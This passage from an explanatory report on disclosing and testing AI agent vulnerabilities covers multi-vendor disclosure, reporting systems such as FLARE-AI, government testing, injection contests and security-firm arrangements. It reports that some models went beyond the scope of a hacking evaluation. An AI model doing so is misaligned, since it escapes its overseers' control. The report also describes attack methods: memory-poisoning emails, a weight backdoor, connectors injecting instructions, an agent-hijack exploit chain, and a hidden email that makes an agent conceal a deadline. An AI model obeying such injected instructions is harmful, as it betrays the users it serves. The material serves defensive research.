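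The attacker can prepare without using the victim's agent. Zhang and colleagues built a "shadow" agent with the parts that most personal agents share, including a mail reader, a memory and a chat window. They scored each draft email on whether the shadow agent saved the false memory and whether its reply revealed the attack, then used the scores to train the model that wrote the emails.

In 56 test cases, the attack succeeded at every stage 49 times on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 40 times on an agent built from Anthropic's Claude Code kit with Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, and on a different kind of memory store. Practising on a generic copy was enough to make the attack work, which is strong evidence that a shared design helps attacks spread, although later models may resist it better. A full disclosure would have to reach the makers of the agents, the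 memory software and the models.

#### A backdoor in a model's weights

The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious training examples to make a model with public weights run an attacker's code. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) puts the cost of such an attack at under $100. If someone uploaded a model like this to a public repository such as Hugging Face, every agent built on it would contain the backdoor. Because the uploader would be the attacker, a researcher would have to warn the repository and the agents' builders, and nobody keeps a full list of those builders.

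#### Connectors that change after approval

Connectors link an assistant to outside services such as Slack or Dropbox. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 of them from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 changed. They gained 1,686 tools, and Slack's connector went from 14 to 32. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data became able to create, edit or delete it, and another 283 began to put their own instructions into the model's input.

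PromptArmor sells monitoring for this problem, and most of the changes it counted were presumably ordinary product updates. The count measures how quickly the risks can change, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked a connector. Such changes also complicate disclosure, because an engineer who tries to reproduce a report a few weeks later may be testing a different set of tools. If a company serves Claude and ChatGPT from the same server, one update could create a new way for data to leave both assistants without any change by Anthropic or OpenAI.

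### One publication date for several vendors

A researcher and a single vendor have only one disclosure date to agree on, but when several vendors share a flaw, attackers can learn from the first public account what to try on the other vendors' products. A vendor can expose the others as easily as a researcher can, by publishing an advisory or releasing a fix whose code reveals the attack.

Vendors may disagree about whether there is anything to fix. Zenity reported attacks on agents from several companies. OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches, while some other vendors called the behaviour intended functionality, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*. A vendor that sees no flaw has no reason to keep the report secret, and the researcher has little reason to wait for that vendor before publishing. But the published attack could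 also work against a competitor's agent that is still being repaired.

The more vendors a flaw affects, the lower the chance that all of them will fix it before the deadline, too. In Project Zero's figures, vendors fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days. If each vendor independently had that chance, all five of a group of five would fix the flaw in time in 44% of cases, and all ten of a group of ten in only 20%. Makers of agents have been slower. Only four of the twelve in Rehberger's August 2025 series had fixed the main flaws by the time he published.

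If a researcher waits for the slowest vendor, that vendor can delay publication indefinitely. The researcher would do better to give every vendor the same deadline on the first day, tell each one that others are affected, and publish at the deadline without the attack text or the details of any product that is still vulnerable. The researcher still has to notify every vendor. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers asked them more than once where to report flaws in several developers' systems. The answer was often to use several reporting systems, each with different questions.

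### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve of these systems in FLARE-AI, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Four belong to AI developers. CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and MITRE run three more. MITRE's is part of ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. The other five are Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN, three public collections of AI failures (AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC), and an OECD framework that some governments use internally but that has no public form yet.

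| Reporting system | Whose systems it covers | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Its own | Yes | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Its own | No | 8–9 | 10–12 | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | Its own | No | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Its own | No | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | Yes | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
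| CISA | Anyone's | No | 18–20 | 28–45 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | No | 15 | 53 | Yes |
| AVID | Anyone's | No | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| 0DIN | Anyone's | No | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Yes | 7 | 19 | No |
| AIAAIC | Anyone's | No | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD framework | Anyone's | No | 7 | 29 | Yes |

A researcher who reported one prompt injection to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme, CERT/CC and MITRE ATLAS would have to fill in at least 45 fields, many of them with the same facts.

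The study identifies five problems with the design of these systems:

1. **Researchers can't easily find them or learn how they work.** Many AI researchers didn't know which channels OpenAI and Anthropic offered, and fewer still knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Only three systems allow anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure.
2. **They accept different things and use different labels.** Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for example, but accepts only three of them in its bounty.
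3. **They ask for different information and often miss what engineers need.** Most have a standard field for the model's name but not for its version or the access route, which for Claude could be its website, its API or another company's product, such as Cursor.
4. **They rarely pass reports on in a form that others can use.** There is no common machine-readable format, and only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finding is already public or soon will be.
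5. **They give little guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess.** This mostly concerns sexual images of children, including synthetic ones, and rarely affects reports of injection.

Eight of the systems have a process for sharing reports, but the recipient can be a government or a supplier. Having a process doesn't show that Anthropic would tell Google about an injection that worked on both companies' agents.

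Part of the comparison is out of date. The researchers looked at Anthropic's form in July 2025, before the company opened its public bounty, and OpenAI has since added its Safety Bug Bounty.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is open-source software meant to connect these systems rather than replace them. Between June and August 2025, its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, four from coordination bodies and three from bounty platforms. Some security researchers also used early versions to report real flaws they had already found.

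The people who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six fields and shows up to thirty, depending on earlier answers. Suppose the hidden email that worked on Maria's assistant also works on two other companies' assistants. The researcher would go through the form roughly like this:

1. Three yes-or-no questions ask whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which of four types of report this is. The researcher used invented records, so no harm has occurred, but an attacker could use the flaw. That makes it a vulnerability report.
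2. The researcher selects the three assistants and can leave contact details. The form then shows the policies that the flaw might violate.
3. The researcher chooses the kinds of impact from a list and describes the flaw. Optional fields take the steps to reproduce it, statistics from repeated trials, the session's identifier (which helps a vendor find the right log), evidence files and any plans to publish.
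4. The form produces a machine-readable file for the researcher to download. FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server by default.
5. The form suggests recipients based on the answers, including the three developers and any relevant coordinators or databases. The researcher picks from them, and the software sends the report through each recipient's automated interface or official email address.

The software can convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and AVID use. Its designers worked with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of these organizations have committed to receiving reports through the software, but accepting a report does not commit them to investigate it, pay for it or fix the flaw.

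#### What the study has not shown

Longpre and colleagues tested the form with experts but don't report how many people have used it since. They have no evidence yet that it leads to more reports, quicker triage or faster repairs, and they leave those questions to later research. The form doesn't yet properly cover flaws that spread through retrained models or other suppliers' software, as flaws in a backdoored model or a faulty connector would.

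Making reports easier to send could also worsen the flood of invalid AI-generated reports that curl and Google have both struggled with, because FLARE-AI would let someone send the same bad report to a dozen triage teams. Security researchers in the consultation warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could overwhelm recipients, and suggested software that detects similar meaning as well as exact copies. For injections, the form could also require trial counts before a report can go to several developers. This would add little work for honest researchers, because a good report needs those numbers anyway.

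Researchers also need to choose recipients carefully. A public database might publish a report before the vendors have fixed the flaw, which could break the rules of a bounty that requires secrecy. Every copy contains the working attack text, so each extra recipient adds another place where an agent might read it.

### What remains of the 2025 proposal

FLARE-AI builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), in which many of the same researchers proposed standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure to send reports to everyone affected.

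The standard report now exists, but no developer has to accept it, and each still writes its own rules of conduct. Disclosure programmes have become somewhat broader. OpenAI pays for reports of injections that hijack another person's agent, and HackerOne offers companies a safe harbour for AI research. But few of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had any rules on AI flaws.

The shared infrastructure is the least complete part. FLARE-AI can send reports to several developers, but it doesn't check that every affected developer has received one, set a common publication date, or settle disputes between developers. People have to do that work, and CERT/CC staff already do it for ordinary software.

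### Who else can pass a report on

**CERT/CC** is the best choice for reporting an injection that works on several companies' agents. It takes reports about any vendor's product, accepts anonymous ones and has decades of experience in contacting many vendors about one flaw. Its staff have developed Vultron, a formal protocol for such cases that tracks what each party knows and has done. Its 45-day rule gives everyone the same deadline. CERT/CC has begun to handle AI flaws, but Longpre and colleagues think the field makes too little use of it.

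**MITRE ATLAS** collects accounts of attacks on AI systems and the techniques behind them. A report there can help defenders recognise a poisoned memory or a new way of leaking data in products that the researcher never tested. Its reporting form is the longest of the twelve. Because ATLAS is meant to build knowledge of attacks, a researcher who wants a flaw fixed should contact the vendors or CERT/CC first.

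**0DIN** pays bounties for AI flaws and coordinates between researchers and the affected vendors. Its form has only ten fields. 0DIN may suit a researcher who wants payment and would rather have someone else deal with the companies, including those that offer no bounty.

**The Frontier Model Forum** is made up of the developers themselves, who agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats. This could spread a warning faster than any public form, but the exchanges are private, so a researcher who reports an injection to one member can't tell whether the others have heard about it and still needs to notify them directly.

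Small open-source agent projects benefit least from these arrangements. They are not members of the Forum, so they depend on someone else to pass on its warnings. FLARE-AI's designers did not consult any of them, or Microsoft, and concede that large companies will find it easier to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. FLARE-AI can still email a small project, but that only helps if somebody reads the email. Nobody seemed to be checking Cline's security channel when Rehberger wrote to it.

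These projects can be as exposed as the large companies' products. Zhang and colleagues' memory attack worked on OpenClaw, NanoClaw and Hermes, and volunteers may have less time than a company's staff to test a fix. A researcher who gets no answer from such a project can ask CERT/CC to take over contacting the maintainers. Including a tested patch with the report would also help, such as a rule that makes the agent ask the user before saving anything from a stranger's email to memory.

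## How do developers work with outside researchers beyond open bounties?

Anyone can enter an open bounty, but bounty hunters usually see only what a customer sees. Developers also arrange other kinds of help in advance. Government institutes test agents under voluntary agreements, sometimes with protections switched off. Public contests offer prizes to hundreds of people for attacking many models under the same rules, and security firms work alongside a developer's own engineers.

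### Government testing of ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could use websites through a remote browser, run code in a terminal and read from services such as Google Drive, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). An attacker who hijacked it could do much of what its user could.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in the ChatGPT Agent product. CAISI began this work in July 2025, after more than a year of evaluating OpenAI's models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Early access helped its team learn how the system fitted together, and the team later attacked the released version. The team included specialists in conventional cybersecurity and agent security, and they used ChatGPT Agent to help find its own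 flaws.

The researchers found two conventional software vulnerabilities. At first they thought other protections in the product would prevent an attacker from exploiting either one. They then combined the two flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the full chain got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

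OpenAI hasn't published the technical details. The hijack presumably let the attacker reach the software flaws through the agent, which was already behind the protections that kept outsiders out. If separate teams had received the reports of the hijack and the software flaws, both might have closed them, because the flaws looked unexploitable on their own and many companies would have treated the hijack as a problem with the model's behaviour. A 50% success rate would also only just meet the minimum that OpenAI later set for injections in its Safety Bug Bounty.

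CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Anthropic took between 19 and 61 days to fix the Claude Code flaws that Check Point reported. CAISI could contact OpenAI's engineers directly, and the engineers were changing a hosted service. One day is too short to retrain a model, so OpenAI probably broke the attack chain by changing ordinary code.

#### The UK institute's deeper access

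The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, but it was looking for something else. Its team searched for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the team:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
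- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- test set-ups with some protections, and the system that bans accounts, switched off

UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities by changing the product, and others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. Several reports described faulty settings that let harmful content in or out without a moderation check. UK AISI found these by testing the whole product as well as the model.

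This access, which a real attacker would not have, lets testers find flaws faster, but outsiders may be unable to reproduce some of what they find. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real user who tried it.

That last protection is much weaker against indirect injection. Someone who plants instructions in an email doesn't need an account with the agent's developer, and can practise on a home-made copy of the agent, as the researchers who poisoned OpenClaw's memory did.

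#### Government testing in 2026

Both institutes helped with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest whose results appeared in March 2026. They received all of its attack data, including attacks that the participating companies can't see.

The UK institute also continued to test OpenAI's models directly, though one evaluation that began on July 25, 2026, measured their ability to hack rather than their resistance to hijacking. The tests ran in realistic simulated networks. On August 3, the institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI then proposed meetings with national institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to agree on safer methods, and called for clearer rules on when to stop a test and whom to notify. Because a capable model can cause an incident during testing, testers need their own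 incident plans.

### Public attack competitions

Contests can pay for attacks that bounties try to exclude. While a bounty usually pays the first person to report a flaw that the company expects to fix, a contest can pay for every successful attack, even when several exploit the same weakness and nobody knows how to remove it. Contests use simulated tools and data, so no real files are at risk.

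The three largest published contests differed in what they asked attackers to do:

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | LLMail-Inject | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Gray Swan, with UK AISI | Microsoft and partners | Gray Swan, with UK AISI, CAISI and AI developers |
| Dates | March to April 2025 | December 2024 to April 2025, in two phases | Late 2025, with later rounds in 2026 |
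| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 839 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 461,640 | 271,588 |
| Test cases | 44 scenarios | 64 combinations of task, model and defence | 41 scenarios |
| Models | 22 | 2 | 13 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | About 3,000 in the main phase | 8,648 |
| Attack texts released | No full dataset | All | 95 |

#### Agent Red Teaming Challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the largest of the three. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it offered $171,800 in prizes. Contestants attacked agents without knowing which model each one used, and some of the models were unreleased. To succeed, they had to make an agent break a stated policy by leaking private data, taking a forbidden action, producing forbidden content or adopting a goal that overrode its safety rules. An AI system judged each attack,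 and if a contestant appealed, experts from the UK institute or its US counterpart reviewed the decision.

Contestants successfully attacked every model in the contest. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks typed into the chat. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. This suggests the agents were much better at resisting attacks from a user than attacks hidden in the data they read.

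These percentages are success rates per user session, and a contestant could make several attempts in one session. They are therefore higher than the success rate per attempt, which was about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), and aren't comparable with rates from contests that count every attempt.

Many of the successes also had no third-party victim. In one scenario, the user tries to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun after it has learned that the user is 14. Buying the gun would be a serious failure, but it is closer to a jailbreak than to the theft of Maria's tax return.

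The organisers selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attempt made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. For most models, ten attempts were enough in nearly all the scenarios. More capable models were not reliably safer. For instance, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks.

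#### LLMail-Inject

Microsoft's contest tested defences as well as models. In Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, contestants sent an email to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised message. They knew which defences they faced but couldn't see the assistant's replies, although the contest told them which steps of the attack had worked. An attack succeeded only if all of these happened:

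1. The assistant retrieved the email when its user asked a question or requested a summary.
2. The defence failed to flag the email.
3. The model called the tool that sends mail.
4. The message went to the right address with the right content. In the hardest version, the content was a confidential profit forecast from another email.

Of roughly 371,000 submissions in the main phase, about 180,000 reached the model's input undetected. The model called the tool in 7,200 of these cases, and about 3,000 attacks, less than 1% of all submissions, succeeded completely. The model called the tool for about 19% of the emails that the defences flagged, compared with 4% of those they missed. Wording strong enough to control the model is therefore also easier to detect.

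The contest compared four defences, separately and together. The first column of results covers the profit-forecast task with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The second gives the average number of failed submissions over all tasks in the main phase.

| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it | Failed tries before a successful team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A filter from Microsoft looks for text typical of injections | 60% | 89 |
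| Spotlighting | Software marks the emails as data by adding delimiters and replacing the spaces | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | A probe checks whether the emails have shifted the model's internal activity away from the user's task | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | A language model gets instructions to flag injections | 32% | 506 |
| All four | An attack must get past every defence | 17% | Not reported |

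The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and the results behind them varied a lot. Still, the LLM judge was clearly the best single defence. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the main-phase attacks that had triggered the tool, the judge detected 99.4% of them. But nearly a third of the teams had got past it on the profit-forecast task, because each team could keep trying until one email got through.

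For the second phase, Microsoft strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. After that, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. Since Microsoft changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which change helped most.

Microsoft released the contest's software, every submission and the results of each defence, and withheld only its production text classifier. Contestants knew in advance that their attacks would become public, and the prize-winners are co-authors of the paper. Outsiders can use the material to check the findings and test new defences on real human attacks, but attackers can study it too. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a summary of the successful techniques. Without any refinement, ten worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

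#### Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The newest of the three contests also required that the victim not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a user's email for anything urgent. A hostile message makes the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. No data leaves the system, so closing outbound channels would not prevent the harm.

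In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then checked whether the agent's final answer concealed it. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the first check, so an attack there could succeed without being concealed.

The contest had a $40,000 prize pool and ran for three weeks. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for work such as shopping or healthcare, fifteen involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attackers succeeded in 4.8%, 2.5% and 3.1% of attempts respectively. The differences between models were larger:

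| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Attackers found at least one working injection for Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and for Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. These models are now old. When the organisers replayed a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

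Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on the danger from attacks that have only one chance to affect the agent. Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew which action the agent had to take, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. But the average success rate also includes thousands of failed experiments. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So a success rate of 0.5% mostly measures how hard it was to find a working attack. A working attack, once found, may be reliable enough to qualify for OpenAI's bounty.

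The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked especially well on other models, with success rates between 44% and 81% on each. None of the selected attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, produced working attacks in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The rules on sharing data can keep a developer from seeing attacks on other companies' models that also work on its own. Each participating developer receives only the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. Under these rules, OpenAI would get the attacks that contestants used against GPT-5 but not the ones that worked on Opus, although many of those also work on OpenAI's models. The two government institutes have the full set and could warn everyone affected. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not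 worked on any closed model. Limiting the release in this way limits misuse, but outsiders need the organisers' help to recheck the main results.

#### From simulated agents to real products

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty on indirect injection, which Gray Swan runs against "production agent harnesses". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what it may do. Earlier Gray Swan contests mostly measured whether a model would follow a hostile instruction in a simulated setting. Attackers in the new one must also get past the permissions and filters around the model in a real product, so the results should better reflect what customers face.

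### Contracted security firms

Hacktron, a small security company, came to OpenAI's attention by breaking in. In July 2026, its researchers took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe how they did it:

1. OpenAI's help forum runs on software called Discourse, which processes the images that users upload. One of its image-handling components lacked a security fix, so the researchers could run their own code on the forum's server.
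2. Forum users can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. A flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system let the researchers use the forum to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in, including employees.
3. Some employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code. Using one such account, the researchers proposed a harmless change to the company's main code repository, which proved their access without reading anything sensitive.

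The connected agent made the break-in much worse, though no prompt injection was involved. A stolen forum login would normally expose little, but this one led to private source code, and could have led to Slack messages and email if employees had connected those too.

Hacktron reported the flaw through OpenAI's public bounty, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. OpenAI paid $6,500 on September 1, before it raised its rates in November. It noted that its rules excluded testing of the forum, and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The researchers had therefore risked losing both payment and legal protection on the first step, which they needed to demonstrate the rest. Attackers aren't bound by a bounty's scope, which is a strong reason to arrange some tests in advance.

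On November 6, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that Hacktron will assess whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services, the kind of connection Hacktron had exploited in July. A contract lets OpenAI authorise tests that its public rules forbid, but Hacktron would still need permission from any other company whose servers the tests reach.

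#### The sprint with Cathedral

Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced a security sprint (a short, intensive search for weaknesses) with a different firm, Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. An earlier internal sprint, which OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes as a "code red", involved more than 250 people and hundreds of systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part. As of November 3, OpenAI had not said when the new sprint would begin.

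Working inside the company should help Cathedral with problems that bounty hunters can't see. The same article summarises a Reuters report on such problems at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that employees with access to its code could read technical details of projects they didn't work on, and that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models. OpenAI told Reuters that it restricts access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

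#### Access to restricted models

Security firms can also gain access to models that the public can't use. OpenAI describes one, Daybreak Red, as specialised for authorised vulnerability research, testing whether flaws are exploitable, and simulated attacks. OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. Through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, approved security companies can use OpenAI's cyber models in their products and client work, but their customers get no direct access. EconoTimes treats this programme as separate from the arrangements with Hacktron and Cathedral, so the programme isn't evidence of which models those two firms will use.

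Access to the restricted models may matter less than it seems, since Hacktron found the image-processing flaw with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by one of OpenAI's competitors. The restricted models are probably most useful for work that ordinary models refuse, such as turning a suspected flaw into a working attack.

### How the arrangements compare

| | Depth of access | Who can attack | Who chooses and pays | What the public learns |
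|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | The public product | Anyone who follows the rules | Researchers choose themselves, and the developer pays for valid reports | The researcher's account, often only with the developer's consent |
| Government institute | Early versions, prototypes and test set-ups with protections removed | A small expert team | The developer grants access, and the government pays its staff | In OpenAI's case, a summary on the developer's website |
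| Public contest | Usually a simulated agent | Hundreds or thousands of people | Entrants choose themselves, and sponsors pay | Success rates for named models, with some or all of the attacks |
| Contracted firm | Potentially internal systems, staff and models | One firm | The developer | Whatever the contract allows |

Deep access is most useful for finding flaws that involve several parts of a system. Finding CAISI's exploit chain required people who understood both the software and the model and had time to revisit flaws that had looked useless. A contestant with only a text box and a simulated inbox couldn't have found it.

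Contests are better at finding unusual wording, but even there a few people did much of the best work. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, four people each created one of the five most widely applicable attack templates. A developer could try to hire those four, but would have had trouble identifying them beforehand. Contests and bounties let unknown people prove themselves, as Hacktron's researchers did.

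### Can the public trust testers whom the developer chose?

A developer can invite friendly testers, steer them away from its weakest products and keep embarrassing results private. A testing firm that hopes for another contract may also avoid annoying the developer.

These incentives probably do little harm to the search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI loses money and customers if an attacker finds a vulnerability that its testers missed, and a security firm that never finds anything is unlikely to be hired again. Hacktron had also just broken into employees' accounts and published how it did so, which makes it an odd choice for a company that wants gentle treatment.

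The incentives are more damaging when the developer decides what to publish. OpenAI's account of CAISI's work is informative, but it describes flaws that OpenAI had already fixed, in a post about the benefits of collaboration. OpenAI doesn't name the two software flaws or give the number of trials behind the 50% figure. If CAISI had found a flaw that OpenAI couldn't fix, OpenAI might have said nothing. Readers can therefore learn from published successes that invited testing can find serious flaws, but not how many remain.

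Government institutes are more independent because the developer doesn't pay their staff. They still depend on the developer for access, since the agreements are voluntary. An institute that publishes harsh results might get less access next time. A legal right to test would remove this pressure. Without one, an institute can protect itself by getting the developer to agree, before the work starts, that it may publish its own summary.

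Contests have better protection against favouritism, though developers pay for them too. Developers helped design the scenarios for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote its paper. But the organisers let anyone enter, hid the models' names and published an attack success rate for every model, including the sponsors' own. Those rules make it hard for a sponsor to hide a bad result. A sponsor could still influence which situations the contest tests, so a good score is weak evidence about products or tools that the scenarios left out.

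A developer could adopt a few of the same protections for contracted work without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish which systems the testers examined, what access they had, how many flaws they found at each severity level, and how many remain open. The contract could also let the testing firm publish its findings a fixed time after a repair. Until developers make such commitments, a statement that an outside firm has examined an agent is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

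## Do these programmes make attacks harder?

Prompt injections succeed less often against agents from late 2026 than against those from a year earlier. It is much less clear how far bug bounties and outside reports are responsible. Developers publish how many reports they receive and how often attacks succeed in their tests, but they rarely connect the two.

### What "harder" could mean

An attack can become harder in at least four measurable ways. A smaller share of attempts may succeed. A working attack may take more time, money or skill to produce. Each success may yield less, as when Maria's assistant can still leak her mail but can no longer open her tax return. Or a flaw may stay open for a shorter time, so fewer attackers can use it. A repair often improves only one of these. When Anthropic stopped Claude Cowork from uploading files to strangers' accounts, prompt injection presumably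 still worked on Claude as easily as before, but attackers gained less from it.

If a developer cuts an attack's success rate $p$ from 10% to 1%, and attempts are independent, the average number of attempts needed for one success ($1/p$) rises from 10 to 100. An attacker who spends an hour researching and writing each email now needs about 100 hours per success instead of 10, and may well look for another victim. For an attacker whose software writes and sends emails for a tenth of a cent each, the cost of a success rises from one cent to ten cents, which is too little to deter them.

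The same improvement matters more if failed attempts can get an attacker caught. Let $d$ be the chance that a failed attempt sets off an alarm that ends the attack. Each try can end the contest through success, with probability $p$, or through detection, with probability $(1-p)d$. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

If $d$ is 2%, cutting the success rate from 10% to 1% lowers this chance from 85% to 34%, however little money or effort each attempt takes. The calculation assumes that the attacker has to practise on the real product. But Zhang and colleagues developed their memory attack on a copy of a personal agent that they had built themselves, where no one would have noticed the failures.

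A test of the programmes also has to show that they caused any drop in the attack success rate. If a developer opens a bounty in the same month as it releases a better model, attacks will fail more often whether or not anyone sends in a useful report.

### Reports and payments

Google has published the most informative figures. In October 2023 it began to reward reports of bugs in its generative AI products. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it had since received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to mitigate the problem, or roughly 23 in total.

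The rate of one in six is similar to that of Google's other bounties, so the AI reports were about as useful as ordinary ones, although they were harder to check. Some of the other AI reports may well have described real flaws. Brown and Jaycox explain that closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and that a problem can disappear and come back as a model's training changes. When Google's staff fail to reproduce an attack, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

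The mitigations are better evidence than the reports or the payments, because each was a product change that resulted from an outsider's work. But Google doesn't describe them or say how well they held up, so they could range from closing off a way to steal email to adding a filter that a reworded attack would get past.

Later figures are mostly about money. Google's rewards for AI flaws had passed $430,000 in total by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek, which later put the payments for 2025 alone at over $890,000. A single event can greatly affect such totals. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that April produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, which would be most of what Google had paid for AI flaws up to October. The event's rewards averaged about $5,700 per report, against about $360 in the programme's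 first year. Google had selected the researchers, who presumably found more serious flaws, so the higher average doesn't mean that its products had become less secure.

OpenAI's count is even less informative about agents. Its security bounty rewarded 209 submissions between April 2023 and March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). That total, about nine a month, covers every kind of flaw, and the programme paid for almost no research on model behaviour at the time.

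The number of reported flaws can rise because a product has more of them, or because more people are looking, the pay is better, the scope is wider or the tools have improved. A fall is just as ambiguous, since researchers may have run out of flaws to find or lost interest in the programme.

#### What duplicates could reveal

Developers could learn more from how often two groups find the same flaw. Suppose outsiders find 40 ways to get data out of an assistant, the developer's own team finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. Outsiders have found 20 of the team's 50, or 40%. If outsiders are equally likely to find any flaw, their 40 findings are about 40% of all the flaws, so the total is about 100. The two groups have found 70 of these, leaving about 30. If only five findings were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 400, with 315 still unknown.

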